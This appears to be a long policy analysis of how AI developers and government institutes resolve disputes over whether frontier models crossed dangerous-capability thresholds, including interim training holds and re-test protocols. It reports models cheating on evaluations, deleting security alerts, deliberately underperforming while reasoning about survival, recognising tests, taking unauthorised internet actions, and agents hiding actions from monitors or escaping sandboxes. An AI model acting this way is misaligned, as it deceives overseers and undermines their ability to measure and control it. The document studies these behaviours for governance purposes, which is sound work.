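OpenAI counted successes differently in different tests of GPT-5.3-Codex. In hacking exercises set in simulated networks, the model passed a scenario if it succeeded once in 16 attempts. On CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, OpenAI measured success on a single attempt because an attacker who has to try many times is easier to detect. Both methods are defensible, but a developer that used one and an institute that used the other would get different scores from the same model.

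In the invented example, suppose the developer allowed one attempt per task and the institute allowed two. If the model has a 41 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, it fails both with probability 0.59² ≈ 0.35, so it succeeds at least once on about 65 percent of tasks. The institute's 62 percent is within one standard error of that figure, so the second attempt could explain the whole gap.

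Real tasks vary more than this. A model that always solves the same 41 tasks and never solves the rest will score 41 however many attempts it gets. A model that always solves 20 tasks, never solves 40, and has a 52.5 percent chance of solving each of the other 40 would average 41 with one attempt and about 51 with two, so the second attempt would explain only ten of the 21 points. The institute can find out how much of the gap comes from the second attempt by scoring its first attempts alone. If that score is close to 41, the number of attempts explains the gap.

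Even then, the dispute would continue if the developer never specified how many attempts the model gets. The model crosses the threshold with two attempts but not with one, and more testing cannot determine which number of attempts is right.

Limits on time and computing raise the same problem. When CAISI tested GPT-5.3-Codex, it found that the model was still making new findings after 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) and tens of hours of analysis. When it later tested a Chinese model, CAISI capped hacking tasks at one million tokens, by its own weighted count. A developer and an institute can find out how much these choices matter by running a sample of tasks with each other's prompts, tools and limits.

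### Different tasks and different human baselines

The Chinese model was DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are public. In April 2026 CAISI found it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results showed it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. They disagreed about general ability rather than a dangerous-capability threshold, but the case shows how two testers can get accurate scores and still disagree.

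CAISI ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a set of hard science questions to rule out errors in its setup. On public tests, DeepSeek V4 was close to Opus 4.6 or ahead of it. It scored 90 percent on those science questions, against 91 for Opus 4.6, and did better on all three mathematics sets. It fell behind on tests that DeepSeek had not reported:

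| Test | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles that are not public | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test | 44% | 60% |
| CAISI's set of hard hacking challenges | 32% | 46% |

CAISI then combined the results into one score per model, 800 for DeepSeek V4 and 999 for Opus 4.6. A 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task, so Opus 4.6 should have about a 75 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving. The 95 percent margin of error was under 30 points for each model, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

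DeepSeek could still object to the method. CAISI weighted five fields equally, and other weights would change the gap and perhaps the ranking. It estimated DeepSeek V4's hacking score from only some of the tasks. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and budgets, according to CAISI. Outsiders can't check PortBench until CAISI publishes it. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it did not choose them because DeepSeek V4 did badly on them.

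The best check for this cause is to score the shared tasks separately from the tasks that only one side used. In the invented example, the model might score 41 on the developer's tasks and 62 on the institute's, no matter which team runs them. The two teams would then disagree about which tasks represent the danger. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's warning that results can also change with the order of the answer options or a switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

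Developers often compare a model's score with those of human experts, and the choice of experts affects the result. OpenAI gave one test of laboratory problem-solving to 19 scientists with doctorates, whose median score was 42 percent and whose consensus score was 54 percent. A model that scored 48 percent would have been above the median but below the consensus, though all the models OpenAI tested scored below both. For another laboratory test, OpenAI set its warning level at 36.4 percent, the 80th percentile of 12 experts. Anthropic compared Mythos 5's work on RNA sequences with both the 75th percentile and the best of 57 human participants. If the 50 percent line in the invented example came from a human baseline, the joint statement should record who took the test, how long they had and which tools they could use.

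### Whether a shortcut counts as success

METR had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it planted code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

METR was trying to measure the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts this roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure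 reliably. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR considered none of these numbers robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. A joint statement should therefore list all the evidence behind each finding, since a finding may not depend on the disputed score.

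Whether cheating should count depends on the ability being tested. Copying a programming answer from the grader reveals little about programming skill, but breaking into the grader may be what a hacking threshold is meant to catch. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex set off the alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and then completed the task. OpenAI called this and a similar case "realistic but unintended tradecraft". After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model could not repeat the trick, and OpenAI recorded the scenario as a failure. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, and would have passed 13 if OpenAI had counted the original success.

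The two sides can check whether they score differently by grading the same transcripts, without running the model again. In the invented example, if 13 of the institute's 62 successes turned out to be shortcuts and both sides agreed to exclude them, the institute's score would fall to 49.

### Evidence that one side cannot show

Testers have good reason to keep some tasks secret, because models learn from published tests. A government that uses only public tests may end up measuring how familiar a model is with the questions. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI, is meant to avoid this. In *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the questions had to be new to the models. But secrecy also prevents a developer from finding a broken task or a wrong answer key.

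Developers also keep some information confidential. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said it understood OpenAI's review to cover only confidentiality, and that it had changed none of its conclusions because of the review. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

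The joint statement can describe secret evidence in general terms without revealing it, for example as "30 unpublished tasks". Each side then recalculates its finding without that evidence. If the institute still scores the model near 62 on the open tasks alone, secrecy does not explain the gap. If its finding depends on the secret tasks, someone both sides trust, such as a joint panel, will have to inspect them.

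### A model that recognises the test

A model may perform differently when it detects a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a reason to. In some cases the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. If a model underperformed only on tests it recognised, and it recognised the developer's test but not the institute's, the developer would get a lower score.

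The main check is to read the model's written reasoning on the tasks it failed, which requires the developer to share it. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning. METR also praised OpenAI for not training the model on that reasoning, because doing so could teach a model to hide its intentions.

A transcript that shows no misbehavior is weaker evidence than one that does. METR warned that if later models misbehave much less, they may only have learned to avoid detection, and that outsiders cannot rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems. The two sides can also compare test scores with the model's performance on similar work inside the company. If the model does much better there, that is reason to doubt the low test score.

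### When both sides accept the scores

The February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the wording of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had classed the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, because it passed the warning level on all three of the company's hacking tests. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards its framework required against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports the group's argument that the release also broke California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

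OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's interpretation also depended on long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or threshold for this ability. It was using substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks independently. A better test might have settled that point, but no test could settle whether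 the framework required autonomy in the first place. OpenAI clarified what the framework meant only in the document that accompanied the release.

The meaning of the Critical cyber threshold became an issue in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, Calvin thought that an internal model involved in the attack appeared to meet the threshold. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading but saw room for dispute. The threshold covers previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in the attack were severe enough. A model may also have to show that it can take control of a computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A further test would settle the dispute only if the model succeeded at every level. If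 it failed on kernels, it could still meet the threshold on the looser reading, though not on the strict one.

Anthropic's June 2026 finding on Mythos 5 is a harder case because it drew on many kinds of evidence. A model crosses the threshold, called CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 is close to the threshold but does not cross it, and that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of success.

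The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from a harmless exercise on protecting crops from disease. Anthropic had six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI models, design a protection strategy with Mythos 5. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists in plant disease. With only six teams, a random ranking would put two generalist teams at the top one time in five, so the result is weak evidence that the generalists were better, though it counts against a large remaining advantage for specialists.

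Anthropic cited Mythos 5's weak open-ended ideas and poor strategic judgement as evidence against this. The model rarely produced an approach that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic also could not verify in a laboratory that the model's biological designs would work.

An institute could accept all of these results and still find that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic itself thinks the model may now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. The disagreement would then be about whether "substitute" means doing some of a specialist's work or most of it. In September, Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the next version, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2.

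Developers do not always explain how they get from test scores to a finding. In 2025 Stein-Perlman criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for this. OpenAI, for example, reported that its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but placed it below the High threshold without explaining why those results did not show a dangerous ability. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 answers some of this criticism because it includes evidence on both sides, but it does not specify what level of inventiveness or judgement would change Anthropic's mind.

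Neither side can appeal to a standard method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on best practice for estimating the risks of advanced AI. The EU's Code of Practice requires "state of the art" methods but does not define them. Nuclear engineers can estimate the probability of an accident by listing the ways a reactor's parts may fail, but nobody can make a comparable list for a general-purpose model.

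The joint statement can make up for part of this if each side writes down, before any further test, what result would change its finding. In the invented example, the developer might accept that the model had crossed the threshold if it scored 50 on one attempt per task, while the institute might insist on two attempts. This disagreement needs a ruling on what the threshold means, although more testing can settle some others.

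| Cause | Check that reveals it | Can a re-test settle it? | What may need a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Compare the gap with its standard error | Yes, with enough tasks | Nothing |
| Different checkpoint or safeguards | Exchange model details and count refusals | Yes | Whether a refusal counts as a success |
| Different elicitation | Swap setups; score first attempts alone | Yes, once both sides accept a setup | How many attempts and how much effort to allow |
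| Model recognises the test | Read its reasoning on failed tasks; compare with real work | Partly, since it may recognise the new test too | Whether a suspect low score makes the finding undetermined |
| Secret evidence | Recalculate each finding without it | Only if both sides accept open tasks, or someone they trust inspects the secret ones | Whether a finding may depend on evidence the other side cannot see |
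| Different tasks | Score the shared tasks separately | Partly | Which tasks represent the danger |
| Different human baselines | Compare who took the test and under what conditions | Partly | Which experts the model has to match |
| Different scoring | Grade the same transcripts | No | Whether shortcuts count |
| Loosely worded threshold | Have each side write down its interpretation and what would change its finding | No | What the threshold means |

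## Deciding which finding governs training meanwhile

Two technical teams may need weeks to work out why their findings differ, and the developer can keep training the model in the meantime. No American, British or European law sets a rule for training during this period, and company frameworks do not fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions like pausing development. It also found that the frameworks do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

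### Five possible interim rules

Suppose an institute finds that a model has crossed a capability threshold and the developer denies it. Legislators could impose one of at least five interim rules, or the two sides could agree on one in advance.

If the developer's finding stands during the dispute, training continues as planned, as happens today under the voluntary frameworks. The developer then gains from delay because it can keep training while the argument continues. If the dispute lasts long enough, the developer will have replaced the disputed checkpoint with a more capable one, and the institute's result will describe a model no longer in development.

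If the institute's finding stands, the developer stops training until someone overturns it. The government's view took effect immediately when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, and nuclear safeguards agreements can require a state to act first and dispute later. Delay hurts the developer and helps its rivals, so the developer has a strong reason to hand over its test logs quickly. The institute loses little by working slowly. But British and American developers share unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if the institute's finding could halt a training run, so this rule would probably need to give the institute a legal right of access to the models.

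If the stricter finding stands, the result is the same, because the institute is reporting the crossing. The institute and the developer's rivals would again lose the least from delay. The outcome differs only when the developer reports a crossing and the institute disagrees, and that dispute needs its own interim rule.

Training could also continue under limits. The two sides might cap the computing power the developer can add, ban new kinds of high-risk training, or require the developer to save frozen checkpoints, which are copies of the model that stay unchanged. Both teams could re-test a frozen checkpoint, and the developer could return to that version if it loses the dispute. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. It voluntarily discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint,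 according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

An interim cap on computing power has to be tight to matter. In 2025, OpenAI's framework called for new evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). Anthropic's called for them at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If OpenAI thought its results needed updating after one doubling, the cap should allow much less growth than that.

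A cap on raw computing power also weakens over time. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If that improvement is steady, the same chips would do 10 to 41 percent more work after one month. A raw cap could therefore work for a few weeks but not for a year. The developer gains from delay if the limits are loose, and the institute has little reason to hurry if they are tight.

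The last option is a hold that expires on a fixed date unless the institute renews it with written reasons. American federal courts have a similar rule for emergency orders issued without hearing the other side. Such an order lasts at most 14 days unless the other side consents to more time or the judge extends it for good cause and records the reasons. The institute gains nothing by delaying, because the hold ends if it does not act. The developer might gain by handing over evidence slowly, so the countdown should pause while the institute waits for material it has requested.

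### When a hold is worth its cost

The choice between stopping and continuing depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, D the cost of a needless hold and H the harm of wrongly continuing. A hold is needless with probability 1 − p, so holding has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. Continuing does harm with probability p, so its expected cost is pH. Holding is cheaper when

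pH > (1 − p)D, which rearranges to p > D/(D + H).

The formula counts no cost for a justified hold, on the view that actually crossing the threshold would have required a stop or new safeguards anyway. It also assumes that the hold prevents all of H.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of models like this one have crossed the threshold. The institute's test detects 80 percent of the models that have crossed and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of those that have not. The developer's test detects 60 percent of the models that have crossed and has the same false alarm rate.

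Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have crossed. The institute reports a crossing and the developer denies it for 200 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 64 of these, and for 800 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 72 of the models that have not crossed. Of these 136 models, 64, or 47 percent, have crossed. The institute's test alone would have given 67 percent (160 of 240). The developer's denial doesn't lower the probability further because its test misses 40 percent of crossings.

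Suppose the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 47 percent. If wrongly continuing would do 20 times as much harm as a needless hold, the break-even probability is 1/21, or about 5 percent, and the developer should stop. If the two harms are equal, the break-even is 50 percent and training narrowly continues. The decision changes when wrongly continuing is about 1.1 times as harmful as a needless hold. At 20 times, a hold would be worthwhile even if the estimate before testing had been that only 2 percent of such models cross the threshold.

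H is the expected harm from continuing during the dispute, not the full cost of a catastrophe. Suppose a needless month-long hold costs $200 million, and the feared catastrophe would cost $200 billion. If a month of wrongly continued training raises the chance of that catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, H is $200 million, equal to D. If it raises the chance by 2 percentage points, H is $4 billion, or 20D. Reasonable people could easily disagree about how much the risk rises, since nobody has enough experience with such models to measure it.

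Barnett's paper supports a high estimate of H. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favours restraining AI development. He argues that governments could not verify the deletion of a catastrophically dangerous model, because its developer can easily copy the files and a few chips are enough to run it. Such a model may be impossible to take back, whereas the harm from a needless hold is delay.

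His argument has less force when the disputed model already exists, because a hold on training can only prevent a more capable successor. H may also be smaller if other developers are building similar models and would continue during the hold, which is why Anthropic now hesitates to pause alone.

The 47 percent figure depends on the two tests making their errors independently. Once the truth about a model is fixed, an error by one team must not make an error by the other more or less likely. This assumption could fail in several ways:

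- A model might recognise both tests and underperform on both. If every crossing that the institute missed also escaped the developer, disagreements would be rarer among models that had crossed, and the probability would fall to 36 percent.
- Both teams might use tasks that leaked into the training data. If every false alarm by the institute were also a false alarm by the developer, a disagreement could arise only when the model had crossed, and the probability would be 100 percent. If half of the institute's false alarms were shared, it would be about 62 percent.
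- The developer might deny every crossing whatever its test showed. Its denial would then be worthless, and the probability would go back to 67 percent.

A hold is the right choice in all of these cases if H is 20D, but if H equals D, the right choice depends on which assumption is correct. The error rates are also uncertain for any real threshold, because measuring them would require a group of models whose true status the testers already knew.

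Limits can be better than either a full hold or no hold. Suppose they cost 30 percent as much as a full hold and prevent 80 percent of the harm. With p at 47 percent, the expected costs are:

| Choice | If H = D | If H = 20D |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues as planned | 0.47D | 9.4D |
| Training continues under limits | 0.25D | 2.0D |
| Full hold | 0.53D | 0.53D |

With these numbers, limits are the best option when H is between about 0.4 and 3.9 times D. Above that range, even a fifth of the harm is too much to accept, and a full hold is better.

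Because the formula does not include time, the calculation that justified the first month of a hold also justifies the tenth if the evidence has not changed. This is a reason to combine the formula with an expiry date, so that the institute has to present new evidence or explain why it has none.

### How developers have paused their own training

OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to stop parts of their training in 2026, though no institute had ruled that one of their models had crossed a threshold. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay Astra (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). The pauses show what a developer can stop and what it costs, but not how a developer would respond to a hold it disagreed with.

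| Pause | What stopped | What kept running |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run until August 28 | Smaller training runs and evaluations, other research, customer products |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models |
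| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, for several weeks; some cybersecurity evaluations | Lower-risk training |

After the July attack, OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked workloads one by one before letting them resume. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards. Its new monitoring system uses additional computing power equal to about 20 percent of the model use it monitors.

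Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that research in other areas and work on customer products continued during the pause. On September 1, four days after restarting the largest run, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

The September pause was broader but shorter. It covered training, evaluation and tool-based use of OpenAI's most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to "hit pause" again (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026). It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

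Anthropic at first seemed to take the opposite position. On August 14, it said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a public divergence between OpenAI and Anthropic. But on August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The two companies were therefore closer in practice than in their public statements.

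Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing them. A developer under a limited hold could make similar repairs while the rest of its training continued.

### Acting when a crossing cannot be ruled out

Developers have sometimes acted before deciding that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against weapons misuse and model theft because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. It did not pause training. OpenAI went further in August 2026, when it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an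 agent, including in training, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The break-even formula supports this practice when the possible harm is much larger than the cost of a precaution. The practice also makes it harder for a developer to ignore an institute. A developer that takes precautions because its own tests leave doubt should explain why a positive result from another competent tester does not leave the same doubt. In the invented example, the developer's own test clears the model, but the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is still 47 percent.

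OpenAI applies a similar rule to individual warnings from its monitoring system. For the most serious warnings, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the warning is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue, but the pause covers a single activity, so an unnecessary pause disrupts little work.

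### The clinical hold

American drug regulation has had a working interim rule for decades. A company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on people, and can normally begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. Under 21 CFR 312.42, the FDA can impose a clinical hold, which delays a planned trial or suspends one in progress. It can do so if the trial would expose participants to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risks. The second ground is similar to a case where an AI developer cannot rule out that its model has crossed a capability threshold.

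The FDA division director responsible for reviewing the drug, or someone acting on the director's behalf, orders the hold. Unless participants face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA first tries to resolve the problem with the company. The order can come by telephone, but it must identify the studies and briefly explain the basis for the hold. The FDA must send a written explanation as soon as possible, and within 30 days. During a hold on an existing trial, the company cannot give the drug to new participants and must take current participants off it unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety.

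To get the hold lifted, the company corrects the problems and sends a complete response. The FDA then has 30 days to answer in writing, either removing the hold or giving reasons for keeping it. Even if the FDA answers late, the company cannot restart until the agency tells it to proceed, though it can ask the agency to reconsider.

The regulator's finding therefore governs. The regulator must give its reasons by set deadlines, but the finding does not expire automatically. This works partly because drug companies need permission to start a trial, while AI developers need no permission to start training. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, cite the FDA's staged approvals as a possible model for controlling AI development. They expect American courts to require new legislation first, and warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

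The FDA's deadlines would also be too slow. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, so a developer could have stopped, repaired its systems and restarted before a written explanation was due. A hold on AI training would need written reasons within days.

### Objections to holds

Officials could use a hold to punish a company they dislike or to help its competitors. Requiring specific written reasons, which Anthropic did not get with the Fable 5 order, would make this abuse harder. Officials would have to identify the checkpoint, the threshold, the test results and the evidence that would end the hold. The law could also exclude grounds unrelated to the threshold and require the institute's technical staff to sign the reasons.

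Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government-run AI project give technical staff a channel for dissent, with a representative who keeps them anonymous. An institute could do the same for testers who think their superiors are exaggerating or hiding a result.

The burden of proof is harder to set. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, meaning a probability above 50 percent. In the invented example, the institute would fail that standard at 47 percent, although a hold would be worthwhile if H were 20D. A lower standard would allow more holds, but more of them would be unnecessary. About 19 in 20 holds imposed at a probability just above 5 percent would turn out to be unnecessary. They would be reasonable precautions under the formula, but the public and the companies might not see them that way.

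The law could therefore allow a short first hold on limited evidence, such as a sound test result that the developer has not explained, and require stronger evidence for each renewal. A developer that withheld its logs or refused access to the model should not benefit from the institute's lack of evidence.

Court review has to be fast to be useful, because an ordinary lawsuit would probably outlast a two-week hold, and a court might then dismiss it because there was nothing left to decide. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the US Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove its case, and allowed a restriction before that only for a short, fixed period. A law on AI holds could similarly require the institute to ask a court for any extension beyond the first renewal. Mark and Scher also advise lawmakers to define what right a developer has to develop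 a model and when that right begins, because the procedural protections a court requires may depend on it.

Testing and paperwork could also leak secrets or the model itself. The FDA does not normally disclose that an application to test a drug exists unless that is already public. An institute could likewise send its full reasons to the developer and the court, and publish only a summary. The frozen checkpoint could stay on the developer's servers while the institute keeps a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, which it could use to detect any later change.

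Sending a model to an outside tester carries risks besides theft. In August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic has since asked testers who use unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to isolate the models by default and stop any run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

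Developers can also object that a hold leaves expensive chips idle. This is a real cost, but OpenAI's August pause shows that a developer can use some of the chips for other work. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research when it moved workloads into its more secure systems. If other work recovers half of D, the break-even at H = D falls from 50 percent to 33 percent, so the 47 percent in the invented dispute now justifies a hold. The developer knows best how much work it could move, so it should estimate D, and the institute should be able to check the estimate.

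### How a hold ends

A hold can end because its time runs out, because new evidence shows that the model has not crossed the threshold, or because both sides accept that it has. If both sides accept that the model has crossed, the duties attached to the threshold replace the hold. If the model has not crossed, the developer resumes training from the frozen checkpoint, or lifts the limits if training had continued under them.

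The developer may also be able to end the hold while the two sides still disagree, by putting in place the safeguards that a crossing would require. OpenAI ended its own pause this way. It restarted its largest run after meeting its new safety and security requirements, four days before it rated Astra Critical, so the restart did not depend on clearing the model. An institute and a developer could agree to the same arrangement, which would let training resume without either side giving up its finding.

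Under a formal hold, the institute or an outside reviewer should confirm that repairs to safeguards work before training restarts. OpenAI tested its September repairs by having teams of AI agents try to escape from restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But OpenAI decided for itself that the repairs were good enough. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

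The order that starts a hold should state the conditions for ending it, so that neither side can change them later. Anthropic set strict exit criteria when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, and most teams had met theirs by early summer. The order should also list each training run separately. Both companies resumed work in stages, and a single condition for everything would delay safe runs until the most difficult run was cleared.

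The institute should publish the end of a hold as promptly as its beginning. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but did not announce it until October 23. A limit on the number of renewals would prevent a temporary hold from becoming permanent, because after the last renewal the institute would have to lift the hold or take the dispute to a joint panel.

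## Re-testing the model

During a hold, the developer and the institute can re-test the model if more testing can settle their disagreement. No current American, British or European rule provides for such a re-test, so the protocol is a proposal. However, official testers already use many of its parts, and sport and food regulation have relied on second analyses for decades.

### The checkpoint and its safeguards

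The institute will want to re-test the checkpoint behind its original finding, because a result on any other version would neither confirm nor refute that finding. The developer may prefer a newer version, especially if it has changed the training since. The result on the frozen checkpoint from the start of the hold should decide the dispute, and the developer can ask for a separate test of the newer one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a model may change enough during a 20-day evaluation that the tested version differs too much from the released one.

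The institute's cryptographic hash cannot show that the model under test is the stored file, so institute staff can watch the developer load the file onto the test servers. They can also send the model a few hundred fixed prompts when the hold begins and again at the re-test, and record the probability it gives each possible next token. The same checkpoint will give the same probabilities both times, apart from small rounding differences between chips, while a retrained one will not. Both sides should also record the running conditions, such as how long the model may reason, since the same file can score lower with less time.

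The version without safeguards should decide the result, because the dispute is about capability. The developer may want to test the public version instead, because customers will use that one and a version without safeguards is dangerous if it leaks. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI asks developers for a "helpful-only" model, which has no safeguards, alongside the version they plan to release. These are different files, so each needs its own hash. The tester should also run both on a few dozen harmless tasks. If the helpful-only version does worse, removing the safeguards may have damaged its abilities, and a low score in the re-test would understate what the public model can do.

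### Tasks that neither side has used

The developer may have trained its model on tasks like those in its own test set, even by accident, and the institute has spent weeks adjusting its prompts to its own set. Outside experts should therefore write a new set to a specification that both sides have signed, covering the subjects, the difficulty and the share of each kind of task.

The developer will want to inspect the tasks, since easy ones would make the model look more dangerous than it is, but the institute will want to hide them so that the developer can't train on them. A workable compromise is to commission 130 tasks and let the developer inspect 30 chosen at random, which serve as practice. The other 100 stay sealed until the run. Afterwards, the developer gets a few days to challenge individual tasks, and the challenges are settled by a rule agreed in advance.

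Running a task on the developer's servers also exposes it to the developer. UK AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests. FedScoop reports that Scale AI has already evaluated about 30 advanced models on DualChem, its chemistry test. Unless similar guarantees covered those runs, testers should not assume that the questions are still secret.

Good tasks are also slow to make. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, gives a sample cyber threshold that a model reaches when it can solve, with 50 percent reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Whoever estimates those times decides which tasks belong in the test. Timing one expert on each of 100 such tasks would take 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, longer than most holds could last. An institute therefore needs a sealed reserve of tasks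 before any dispute begins.

### How much effort to allow

The elicitation budget should set the number of attempts per task, the time or tokens per attempt, the tools, any fine-tuning and the hours of expert staff time. The developer will argue for matching the effort of a realistic attacker. The institute will want the strongest effort it can manage, because a determined attacker would keep going after a tester stopped.

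The two sides should be able to settle most of this argument by checking which attackers the threshold covers. UK AISI adapts its effort to the attacker it is worried about. For inexperienced attackers, it suggests taking prompts directly from recorded conversations with such users, and for well-resourced ones it uses more specialised elicitation. A threshold about novices therefore justifies a smaller budget than one about expert teams. If the two sides still can't agree on whether to allow the model one attempt or two, the tester can allow two at every task and report the scores for one attempt and for two. A joint panel can then choose between the scores without another test.

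Each side may also bring its own set-up of prompts and tools. The tester should try both set-ups on the 30 practice tasks, choose the better one and freeze it before opening the sealed tasks. UK AISI separates practice and test tasks because tuning a set-up on the scored tasks makes a model look more capable than it is. Thirty tasks cannot reliably distinguish set-ups that perform almost equally well, but the choice between such set-ups matters little.

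### The pass rule and its guard band

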